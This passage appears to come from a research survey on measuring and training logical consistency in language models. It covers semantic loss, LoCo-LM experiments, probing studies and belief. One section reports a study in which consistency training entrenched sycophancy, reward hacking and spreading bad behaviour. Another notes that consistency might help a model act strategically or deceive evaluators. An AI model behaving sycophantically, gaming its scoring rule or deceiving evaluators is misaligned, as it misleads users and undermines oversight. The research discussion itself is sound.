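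Another weakness is that the loss penalises coherent probabilities, such as the 0.5 and 0.5 in the last row of the table. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken et al., 2024) proves that when a model treats its answers as independent, this loss reaches its minimum only if the model is certain of enough answers to guarantee the rule. For an implication, that means p = 0 or q = 1. The paper gives the example of a traffic light that can't be red and green at once. The loss makes the model rule out one of the colours, even if nothing in the image favours either.

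*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) replies that this analysis leaves out the negative examples that normally accompany the loss, and reports experiments in which assuming independence helped. The arithmetic for a single rule is unchanged, but other training examples may counteract the push towards certainty.

### LoCo-LMs

Calanzone and colleagues used the semantic loss in a 2024 workshop paper to train what they call logically consistent language models, or LoCo-LMs. They recognised that the rule alone can harm accuracy, because it is satisfied whether the condition is true or false. Their remedy was to add the condition's known truth value to the constraint. If the condition is true, the only acceptable combination is to affirm both statements, and the loss becomes

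−log(pq) = −log p − log q

At the starting point in the table, this loss is 1.83. Affirming the conclusion lowers it to 0.33, and denying the condition raises it to 3.91, so the model can no longer reduce the loss by denying the condition.

But −log p − log q is also the ordinary loss for two separate statements both labeled "true". Neither term depends on the other answer, so the loss no longer compares the two answers. The rule only supplies a label for the conclusion. With this remedy, LoCo-LM training is close to ordinary training on extra facts derived from the rules.

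The first experiment used Macaw and the *BeliefBank* rules. The training set had 1,072 labelled facts about seven subjects: an albatross, an adder, an ant, an ape, a cypress, a daffodil and a computer. Calanzone and colleagues trained the model on the rules and the 796 facts that served as a condition in some rule. They withheld the labels of the other 276 facts, which appeared only as conclusions. They then tested the model on 85 other animals and plants.

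| Training | Labelled facts | F1, conditions | F1, conclusions | F1, all | Consistency (1 − τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| None, repaired by ConCoRD | 0 | not given | not given | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary, conditions only | 796 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| LoCo-LM, conditions and rules | 796 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary, random 10% of facts | about 107 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
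| LoCo-LM, random 10% of facts | about 107 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, random 75% of facts | about 804 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| LoCo-LM, random 75% of facts | about 804 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The LoCo-LM did better than the solver-based system ConCoRD and took about a third less time to answer. Its large lead over ordinary training in the third and fourth rows is misleading, because ordinary training matched it when it used about the same number of facts, drawn at random. The rules helped most when the training data had no labels for conclusions, as we would expect if the rules mainly supply those labels.

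The paper also doesn't adequately explain why ordinary training collapsed in the third row. Calanzone and colleagues attribute the collapse to the shortage of true statements in the data, but random samples from the same data should have a similar shortage, and they caused no collapse. The facts that serve as conditions probably include even fewer true statements than the rest. A baseline with equal numbers of true and false statements would have shown how much of the gap came from this imbalance.

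### Several rules at once

The 2025 version by Calanzone and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B, using the implications, the rule that a statement and its negation need opposite verdicts, or both together. These are test scores averaged over four pairs of answer words:

| Training | F1 | Implication consistency (1 − τ) | Negation consistency | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 52.3 |
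| Ordinary | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 116.9 |
| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 62.2 |
| Implications | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 67.2 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 62.2 |

Training on implications made the model almost perfect on them but almost always wrong on negation. Someone who measured only τ would have missed the failure on negation. An F1 of 0.98 means that the model gave the right verdict on nearly all plain statements. Since it gave the same verdicts on the negated versions, it must have been answering them as if the word "not" were missing.

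Training on both kinds of rule gave the best balance, but accuracy and implication consistency were clearly lower than with training on implications alone. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 19% to 28% with the LoCo-LM methods. This is a much smaller loss of fluency than ordinary training caused, but Calanzone and colleagues are too generous in describing it as no harm.

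The model trained only on negation did not generalise to other pairs of answer words, which is not visible in the averages. It scored 0.92 with "true" and "false" and 1.00 with "yes" and "no", which appear to be the two formats used in training. But training lowered its score from 0.45 to 0.01 with "correct" and "incorrect", and from 0.05 to 0.00 with "right" and "wrong". The model trained on both kinds of rule scored at least 0.76 with every pair of words, so its improvement depended much less on the format.

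### Transfer to other data

In the first of two further tests on different data, Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 1,227 ConceptNet constraints about six general categories, such as "dog" and "boat", then tested it on 432 narrower ones. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72, implication consistency from 0.63 to 0.80, and negation consistency from 0.26 to 0.42. The test used only true facts that the narrower category shares with the broader one, so a greater tendency to answer yes could explain part of the gain in F1.

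The second test applied the models trained on *BeliefBank* to EntailmentBank's chains of science statements. Every statement in EntailmentBank is labelled "true", so the test can't distinguish a model that has learned to respect implications from one that accepts any science statement. With yes/no answers, the untrained model scored as low as 0.38, while the model trained on implications scored 0.99 on chains of every length. That model answered "yes" 2,557 times, gave 78 invalid replies and never answered "no". The model trained only on negation also never answered "no" and scored 0.99.

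### A general objective for consistency

Pres and colleagues propose a single training objective that covers paraphrases and user opinions as well as implications. They define a function φ that takes a group of questions and the model's answers, and returns 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't. In its simplest form, the training objective is to maximise

L + λ × (average φ)

L is an ordinary training objective, such as matching known correct answers, and λ sets the weight of consistency relative to L. RankAlign, which aligns a model's verdicts with its completions, fits this general scheme.

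Without L, a model could get a perfect score on a set of positive implications by answering "no" to everything. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend keeping L, either during consistency training or as a limit on how far the model may drift from its earlier version. Known correct answers tie the model to the facts, whereas limiting drift preserves the earlier version's mistakes as well as its knowledge.

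Pres and colleagues also consider several objections, including that their proposal only moves the difficulty, since someone still has to specify φ. They reply that it is easier to judge whether two answers fit together than to write the correct answers, and that language models can do much of the judging. Their reply is plausible for paraphrases, but a wrong rule or a mistaken judge would train errors into the model.

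Their own example shows how easily this can happen. A model learns the supposed new fact that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, and should then reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. That is reasonable, but their formal rule requires opposite answers to any two statements that contradict each other. Both statements here are actually false, so the rule would penalise a well-informed model for rejecting both.

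Another objection is that consistency may make a model too rigid for tasks that need flexibility. Pres and colleagues call this an open question, and argue that some loss of accuracy may be worthwhile for a model whose behaviour is easier to predict and audit. A further objection is that hand-designed structure has often lost out to larger models and more data. They reply that they constrain only the model's outputs and leave its architecture alone. They also discuss whether strong pressure for consistency could give a model a stable picture of itself, which might help it behave strategically. They don't think this rules out the approach, but they want developers to test for deception and awareness of being evaluated. The paper has no experiments of its own to support these replies.

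### When consistency preserves a fault

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven existing consistency training methods on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained each model to misbehave in one of four ways, then trained it for consistency. In most of the methods, the model generates answers, sometimes selects or revises them, and trains on the result. Two others train the model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue.

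| Fault | Runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Bad behaviour spreading from narrow harmful training | 72% of 160 |
| Exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task | 63% of 175 |
| Relying on accidental patterns in the data | 50% of 173 |
| Sycophancy | 25% of 174 |

The sycophantic models had learned to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, even wrong ones. Africa and Mani suggest that agreeing with the user is a stable habit, so a model tends to do it across different samples and prompts, and training on those answers strengthens the habit. A control that trained on one answer per prompt, without selection or revision, left sycophancy about the same (−0.7 percentage points). Training on answers the model had first revised raised sycophancy by 7.8 points.

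The result has important limits. The models were already sycophantic before the consistency training. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 models, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base versions but fell by 0.2 points in those already trained to follow instructions. None of the seven methods compared a statement with another that follows from it. Still, the same danger applies to implications. A model that says a whale is a fish and has gills already satisfies the rule that fish have gills, so training it on its own consistent answers would reinforce both errors.

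### Training on definitions and contradictions

If missing information about word meanings causes some violations, training on definitions might reduce them. Amouhadi (2026), in *When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object*, took a step towards testing this with two adapters for Llama 3.1 8B. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the model's original weights stay fixed. Amouhadi trained one on 950 tautologies and definitions, such as "Every dog is a canine", and the other on 110 assertions that an invented object, Artifact Alpha, is both a square and a circle.

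Amouhadi then asked each version of the model what Artifact Alpha was, using seven prompts and 500 trials per version. The original model suggested a shape that might reconcile the descriptions, such as a cylinder, in 9.0% of trials, and the model trained on contradictions did so in 1.0%. The share of answers naming only one of the two shapes rose from 3.6% to 30.8%. Amouhadi concludes that training on a contradiction suppresses the model's ability to combine ideas creatively.

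The experiment can't support that conclusion, because it has no comparison with harmless training of the same kind. An adapter trained on 110 sentences saying that Artifact Alpha is a square might also stop suggesting cylinders. The paper gives no behavioural results for the adapter trained on definitions, which also used a different amount of data and a tenth of the learning rate used for the contradictions. The significance tests also treat 500 answers to seven prompts as independent.

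The study also does not compare truths of meaning with ordinary facts, although its subtitle suggests that it does. It is true by definition that nothing is both a square and a circle, so the second adapter learned to violate a definition. Naming only one shape could even count as an improvement in a consistency test, because the two shapes are mutually exclusive. A more useful experiment would train one adapter on definitions and another on the same number of similar factual sentences, with identical settings, then compare their violation rates on words that appeared in neither set.

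### Success beyond the trained rules

A lower violation rate on the trained rules may show only that the model has learned some new answers. To find out whether it has learned to respect implications, a tester has to change something between training and testing:

| What changes | Rule in training | Question in the test |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | bird → has wings | Does a sparrow have a beak? |
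| The direction | bird → animal | Is something that isn't an animal ever a bird? |
| The word | sparrow → bird → animal | If a dax is a bird, is a dax an animal? |
| The facts | bachelor → unmarried | Is Tom still a bachelor now that he has married? |

The *BeliefBank* experiments tested the model on different animals from those in training, but on nearly the same rules. Their 14,005 training constraints came from applying 2,224 general rules to seven subjects, so at least 2,000 of those rules must have appeared in training. The model's original training had also covered the test animals, and Calanzone and colleagues think that these animals' similarity to the training subjects may explain the good results. Using an invented word such as "dax" removes that advantage. The tester should use a separate round of training to teach the model that a dax is a bird, since stating this in the prompt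 would turn the question into a test of inference.

A model trained on the rule that every bird is an animal should be tested on whether it respects the contrapositive and whether it has started accepting the converse, that every animal is a bird. Calanzone and colleagues report self-consistency scores for reversed rules, but the scores are hard to interpret because the printed formula counts the wrong cases. For the bird rule, it counts a violation when a model rejects "A dog is not an animal" and accepts "A dog is not a bird", although both answers are correct.

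The last kind of test edits a fact and checks what else changes. If a developer retrains a model on the fact that Tom has married, the model should stop calling him a bachelor, but its answer about where he lives shouldn't change. Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, released in 2023 and published in 2024, to measure how far edits spread. Calanzone and colleagues cite it among the evidence that editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, don't reliably update logically related facts. Later methods also try to train the model on an edit's consequences. Akyürek and colleagues introduced one in 2024, which Pres and colleagues describe as a single round of finding a consistent set of outputs and training the model towards it.

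Meaning-based implications are especially suitable for testing edits because the correct outcome is clear. If the edit is that Tom has married, the model should no longer answer that he is a bachelor. If the edit is instead that Tom has moved to Paris, it isn't clear whether the model should answer that he speaks French, so an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the model handled the edit correctly. The tester should record the model's answers before the edit and report two rates: the share of answers that changed among those that should have, and the share that stayed the same among the rest. Both are needed because a model that rejects every old statement about Tom would do well on the first and badly on the second.

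## What an inconsistency rate shows about stored concepts

A violation rate counts conflicts between answers without showing what caused them. Suppose a model reads a short description of a woman called Ann and answers that she is a widow. In a separate conversation, it reads the same description and denies that Ann's spouse has died. The model may never have stored the link between "widow" and a spouse's death, but there are four other possible explanations:

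- It has stored the link but did not use it.
- It misread one of the questions.
- One of its answers was biased or noisy.
- The tester's rule was wrong. A "golf widow", for example, has a living spouse who is always out playing golf.

### Separating the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different result in follow-up tests:

| Explanation | Follow-up test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
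| The rule is wrong | Ask people to describe an exception | They describe one that makes sense |
| Noise | Repeat both questions ten times | The usual answers don't conflict |
| Bias | Ask the reversed questions too | The model says yes to a claim and its opposite |
| Misreading | Reword the question | The conflict appears with only one wording |
| Link stored but not used | Ask the model to define "widow" before it answers | The conflict disappears |
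| Link not stored | Put a definition of "widow" in the prompt | The conflict disappears only now |

Of the last two tests, only the second supplies the link, by including a definition in the prompt. That definition may remove the conflict whether or not the model had already stored the link, so the tester should ask for the model's own definition first.

To test whether the problem is specific to "widow", the tester can replace it with an invented word. The tester writes "A velk is someone whose spouse has died. Ann is a velk" and asks whether Ann's spouse has died. A model that answers correctly can read the question and apply a definition, so the problem probably lies in what it has stored or retrieved for "widow". If it gets this wrong too, the problem is more general.

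Suppose a model breaks 200 of the 2,000 constraints that apply to it, so τ is 0.10. The tester runs the follow-up tests in order, with these invented results:

| Step | Violations explained | Violations left |
|---|---|---|
| Drop rules with real exceptions | 20 | 180 |
| Take the majority of ten answers | 70 | 110 |
| Balance and vary the wording | 40 | 70 |
| Ask for the model's own definition first | 50 | 20 |
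| Supply a definition | 15 | 5 |

Only 15 of the 200 violations look like missing links, so a model with a 10% violation rate could be missing fewer than 1% of the links tested.

If a tester re-asks only the questions that produced a conflict, almost any change to the prompt will seem to help, because some of the answers would have changed anyway. The tester should therefore also try adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length, and re-ask some questions that produced no conflict to see how many new conflicts appear.

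A tester with access to a model's internal activity can also look for the link directly and change it. If the answer changes as a result, the model was using the link. If a probe detects the link but changing it has no effect, the model may have stored the link without using it, or the probe may have picked up something that only accompanies the link.

### Category and similarity

An early experiment of this kind found that models don't treat category membership as a yes-or-no matter. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) asked four small models questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" Because "daxable" is an invented word, the models couldn't rely on a stored fact about corgis and had to connect them with dogs. In half of the 4,032 pairs, the second item didn't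 belong to the category named first. Some of these non-members were similar to the category, such as a bee for "bird", and others were dissimilar, such as a cabinet.

The models answered 79% to 90% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and on how the researchers measured similarity. But they were more likely to say yes when the two things were alike. The probability of "yes" correlated at 0.59 to 0.68 with a similarity measure based on people's judgements of which of three things was the odd one out. Some correlation is unavoidable, since members of a category usually resemble it more than non-members do. However, similarity also raised the average probability among members alone and among non-members alone.

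The researchers then trained a method to find the part of the model's internal activity that encodes whether one thing is a kind of another. They copied this part from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed as expected. For example, copying it from a question about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids should change the second answer from "no" to "yes". The last column covers only pairs where category and similarity suggest opposite answers, such as penguins (birds that are unlike most birds) and bees.

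| Model | Correct answers | Copying works, all kinds of pair | Copying works, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 85% | 67% |

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra conclude that the models' representations of category and similarity are entangled. The size of the effect depends on how similarity is measured, and with a text-based measure the success rate fell by only 3 to 5 points. Some of the drop may come from ordinary mistakes. The models probably answered the conflicting pairs less accurately to begin with, and copying can't produce the right answer if the model would have answered both prompts wrongly.

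If these findings carry over to current models, a violation involving penguins is weak evidence that a model hasn't stored the fact that they are birds. The model may have stored it but given it less weight because penguins are unusual birds. A tester can check this by comparing typical and unusual members of the same category. "Birds are daxable" can also be true with exceptions, as "Birds can fly" is, so a model can consistently accept it and deny that penguins are daxable. A tester can avoid this problem by using "Every bird is daxable", which allows no exceptions.

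### Categories learned from ordinary text

Models can learn categories from text that never names them. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, invented eight things with made-up names and arranged them in a three-level hierarchy. They then trained existing Pythia and OLMo 2 models further on ordinary text mixed with sentences about which things had which properties. Things in the same category shared more properties, but nothing else in the text indicated the categories.

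One of the eight things also had a property that no sentence gave to its closest neighbour. The models still assigned this property a higher probability for the neighbour than they assigned to properties of things elsewhere in the hierarchy. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text. When they grouped the eight things by the similarity of the models' internal activity, the groups matched the hierarchy exactly for OLMo 2 1B and almost exactly for Pythia 160M.

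Larger models learned the individual facts faster but extended properties along the hierarchy less. The researchers suggest that a large model can memorise each fact separately, so it has less need to represent what the facts have in common. If so, a model might accept both "A sparrow is a bird" and "A sparrow is an animal" as two separate facts, without having stored any link from "bird" to "animal". A low violation rate on familiar words is therefore weak evidence that a model has the link. Training the model that an invented thing such as a "dax" is a bird, as described earlier, avoids this problem.

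When the prompt contained enough examples that grouped the things differently, the models followed the prompt instead of their training. A tester who puts examples in the prompt could therefore cause a violation even though the model has stored the right category.

This experiment differs greatly from a test of entailment. Its hierarchy was tiny and had no exceptions, and one thing having a property doesn't entail that its neighbour has it too. The experiment shows that models can learn categories from ordinary training, but not that they apply them reliably when answering questions.

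### The direction of a category link

A model that has stored the link between "dog" and "animal" also needs to have stored its direction. The probes in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* seemed to show that models represent a word's relation to a broader category better than its relation to a narrower one. When the researchers reversed the words in each pair, they also swapped the correct labels, with these results for Llama 3.1 8B:

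| Original label | Accuracy, original order | Correct label after reversal | Accuracy, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| hypernym | 0.88 | hyponym (narrower word) | 0.81 |
| hyponym | 0.89 | hypernym | 0.65 |

After the reversal, the correct label for the pairs in the bottom row is "hypernym", so the 0.65 is the probe's accuracy at recognising hypernyms. The study's main experiment also found hypernyms harder to recognise, with a best accuracy for Llama of 0.75, compared with 0.84 for hyponyms. The researchers, however, interpret the larger fall in the bottom row as a weakness in how the model represents hyponyms. The paper also uses the labels inconsistently. Its list of examples labels "dog" to "animal" as a hypernym pair, but its description of the reversal test gives that label to "animal" to "dog". There is evidence of an asymmetry, but it isn't clear which direction the model represents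 better.

In another experiment, the researchers removed the internal features most associated with each relation. The probe for Llama then stopped giving the correct label for 41% of hyponym pairs and 35% of hypernym pairs. The researchers measured only the effect on the probe, so Llama's own answers might not have changed.

Probes can also underestimate what a model has stored. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* tested transitivity more strictly than the earlier study, in which a classifier got about 80% of longer links right. Its probes were trained only on direct links, such as from "robin" to "bird", and were tested on new words. On a scale where 0 is the score of a probe trained on random numbers, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.25 on direct hypernyms and 0.15 on longer links. But the main results use only the model's final layer, and the probes can detect only simple patterns.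 A low score shows that this kind of probe can't find the relation in that layer, but the model may have stored it elsewhere or in another form.

### Logical validity and plausibility

A model may also reject a conclusion that follows from statements it has accepted because the conclusion sounds false. For example, it might accept that seahorses are fish and that seahorses can grip things with their tails, but deny that any fish can do so.

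Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured this bias with 1,280 syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The conclusion was true in half of them and false in the other half. The models had to judge only whether it followed from the premises. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5 32B:

| Conclusion | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
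|---|---|---|
| follows and is true | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| follows but is false | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| doesn't follow but is true | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| doesn't follow and is false | 98.0% | 100.0% |

The average advantage when truth and validity agreed was 35 percentage points for direct answers and 10 points with written reasoning. For Qwen3 14B, reasoning reduced the advantage from 21 points to about 1.

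The researchers looked for the cause in the models' internal activity. They subtracted the average activity when a model answered "invalid" from the average when it answered "valid", and did the same for "false" and "true". In Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3 14B, the two differences had a similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Comparisons with two other yes-or-no tasks gave values between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding or subtracting the true/false difference could change a model's verdict on whether an argument was valid, and the valid/invalid difference could change its verdict on whether a statement was true.

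This is good evidence that the models mix up the two judgements, but it doesn't fully explain the bias. Written reasoning greatly reduced the bias without significantly changing the similarity between the two directions. The researchers also reduced Qwen2.5's bias from 35 points to 7 by adding the average difference in activity between the two tasks. They picked the layer where this worked best, so the result may overstate the effect.

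A conclusion's plausibility can distort a violation rate in either direction. A model may accept a conclusion that sounds true without connecting it to the condition, or reject one that sounds false even though it has stored the link. Comparing τ with its baseline partly corrects for this.

### Inconsistency in people

People are also inconsistent about categories. Many agree that a car seat is a chair and that chairs are furniture, but deny that a car seat is furniture. They may be judging each pair by overall resemblance. A car seat has a back and a seat and holds one person, so it is enough like a chair to count as one. A chair is a good example of furniture because it is movable and belongs in a home, but a car seat has neither feature. Category judgments based on resemblance therefore need not be transitive.

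People also contradict themselves over time. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty college students judged 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", in two sessions. Their answers were consistent for clear members of a category and clear non-members, such as chairs and cucumbers for the category "furniture". For borderline items such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their answers between sessions.

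Similarity also affects people's inferences. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra describe experiments by Steven Sloman (1998) in which people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, even though they agreed that both were birds. Sloman concluded that people may compare categories for similarity instead of consulting a stored hierarchy.

Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed the idea of a stored hierarchy in 1969. In their account, someone could infer that canaries breathe from what they know about broader categories, without having stored it as a fact about canaries. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic were still testing this proposal in *Semantic Memory Redux* (2012), so researchers have long studied whether people, too, store separate facts or links.

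Nobody concludes from the car seat example that people lack the concept of furniture, so it would be unfair to conclude that a model lacks it from the same pattern of answers. But the human results justify this leniency only where a category has fuzzy edges or unusual members. They don't show that people who understand "widow" would call someone a widow but deny that her spouse had died.

A tester can measure how often people are inconsistent by asking them the same questions in two sessions a few weeks apart. If people violate the rules about furniture 15% of the time, a similar rate in a model is not evidence that the model lacks the concept. If people violate the rules about widows 1% of the time and the model does so 15% of the time, the model has a problem that vague language doesn't explain. For someone who needs reliable answers, though, the model's inconsistencies are just as harmful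 when people share them.

### Comparing definitions with regularities

The matched pairs described earlier, such as the rules from "grandfather" to "parent" and to "over twenty", can help show whether models store what words mean separately from general facts about the world. If a model stores definitions separately, it might follow the definitional rules more reliably. If it learns both kinds of rule in the same way, it should break them equally often once the tester has removed other differences.

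The two conclusions should share a condition, use equally common words, and appear alongside that condition about equally often in ordinary text. The model should also answer yes to both conclusions equally often across the whole test.

Suppose a tester writes 400 pairs of rules, one definitional and one empirical, with each pair about a different word. The model accepts the condition in every pair but breaks 28 of the definitional rules (τ = 0.07) and 52 of the empirical ones (τ = 0.13). These results could mean several things.

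The difference in violation rates between definitional and empirical rules isn't evidence of a difference in stored concepts if the base rates of "yes" explain it. Suppose the model says yes to 86% of the definitional conclusions and 74% of the empirical ones. If its answers to the conclusions didn't depend on its answers to the premises, the violation rates would be 0.14 and 0.26. Both observed rates are half of those values, so the model's answers to premise and conclusion are equally connected for both kinds of rule.

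Nor does it count if word frequency explains it, as in this example:

| Rules | Common words | Rare words | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | 16 of 320 broken (5%) | 12 of 80 broken (15%) | 28 of 400 (7%) |
| Empirical | 4 of 80 broken (5%) | 48 of 320 broken (15%) | 52 of 400 (13%) |

The model does equally well on both kinds of rule when the words are equally common. The overall gap appears only because the definitional rules use words that are more common.

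If the base rates and frequencies do match, the remaining question is whether the gap could be chance. Suppose the model breaks both rules in 12 pairs, only the definitional rule in 16, and only the empirical rule in 40. The difference is 24/400, or 6 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(16 + 40 − 24²/400) / 400 = 0.018.

The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 10 points, which excludes zero. With only 50 pairs, a gap of the same size could come from 2 pairs where the model breaks only the definitional rule and 5 where it breaks only the empirical one. The interval would then run from about −4 to 16 points, which includes zero.

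Even a reliable gap would leave another explanation open, since ordinary text may contradict definitions less often than it contradicts facts. Invented words avoid this problem because the tester controls everything the model reads about them. One model could learn these sentences, repeated in varied forms:

- The word "norp" means an unmarried baker. Every norp comes from the town of Brona.

Another copy of the same model could learn the same information with the roles swapped:

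- The word "norp" means a baker from the town of Brona. Every norp is unmarried.

The tester then trains both copies on the fact that one of the norps has married. The copy that learned "unmarried" as part of the definition should stop calling him a norp. The copy that learned it as a regularity should still call him a norp and treat him as an exception. If the first copy drops the label in 70% of cases and the second in 30%, they treat definitions and regularities differently. If both drop it in 70% of cases, the model probably learned only that norps are unmarried, not whether this is part of the meaning. A difference would still not prove that the model stores the two kinds of information in separate places.

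Two existing experiments come close to testing whether models store definitions separately from other facts, but neither makes the necessary comparison. Sobotka and colleagues used invented words and controlled how often each fact appeared, but they did not present some links as definitions and others as regularities. Amouhadi trained one adapter on definitions but did not train a matching adapter on ordinary facts.

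### Consistency and belief

Suppose a model violates 10% of a set of well-checked definitional constraints, even after the tester has ruled out noise and bad wording. Philosophers and researchers disagree about whether such a model has beliefs, partly because they disagree about what role consistency plays in having beliefs.

On one view, a system must be consistent to have beliefs at all. Smolin and Wilder cite a version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. A model whose answers constantly conflicted would fail this condition. But people also contradict themselves and still have beliefs, so the condition can't require perfect consistency.

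Some apparent conflicts are also compatible with a single underlying belief. Smolin and Wilder discuss a model that gives an event a 60% chance but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. In their experiments, weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt presented the action as a bet. This shift was systematic, so a single inferred degree of belief still helped predict the answers, even though the models did not convert it into actions as instructed. The shift largely disappeared in the strongest models.

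A belief may also belong to a single conversation rather than to the model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each of 30 cases per domain five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. If each conversation has its own beliefs, conflicting answers from two conversations may be more like two people disagreeing than one person contradicting themselves. Repeating each question many times shows whether the model usually reaches the same position.

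Other researchers treat consistency as a matter of degree. Dies and colleagues measure how far a model departs from exact coherence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures how closely models follow the rule for updating probabilities when they get new evidence. Among models trained only to predict text, larger and more capable ones followed it more closely. This approach suits measurement well, but it doesn't settle how much coherence is enough for belief. Coherence alone can't be enough, because then the system that always answers 1/3 and 2/3 would have beliefs.

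*Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) instead treats consistency as a norm that believers ought to meet but can break. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because the norm applies to anyone who has beliefs. A toaster can't be irrational because the norm doesn't apply to it. On this view, a 10% violation rate can't show that a model has no beliefs, and we first need to know whether the norm applies to the model at all.

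On this view, whether a model's internal states are beliefs depends on how developers trained it. A belief, unlike an act of imagination, is defective if it is false. If a model is trained only to predict text, its internal states are supposed to help it do that, and a false representation that helps isn't defective. So these states aren't beliefs, even if they represent the world. If developers then train the model to be truthful, its states can become defective when they are false. They should then also be consistent, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

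Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback rewards what raters believe to be true, which may not be close enough to rewarding truth. They point out that people face a similar problem, because perception shows us only how things appear. Another objection is that their view makes belief depend on a model's history. Two models with identical weights would give identical answers, but if only one had acquired those weights through training for truthfulness, only that one would have beliefs. Someone who attributes beliefs to predict behaviour would see no reason to distinguish them. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that a model's history determines what its states are for, as a tool's history does, and therefore whether a contradiction counts as a fault.

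Their view also makes a violation rate harder to interpret. Training text is full of contradictions, so a model that gives contradictory answers may be failing to be consistent, or it may be reproducing its training text accurately. Hofweber and colleagues think that telling these apart requires training text with a known amount of contradiction. They describe a related experiment by Hase and others (2024), which trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text of this kind. The model's probabilities appeared to track how inconsistent the text was. Contradictory text explains conflicting answers about Kant's life better than it explains conflicting answers about widows, since sources often disagree about a person's history but seldom describe a widow whose spouse is alive.
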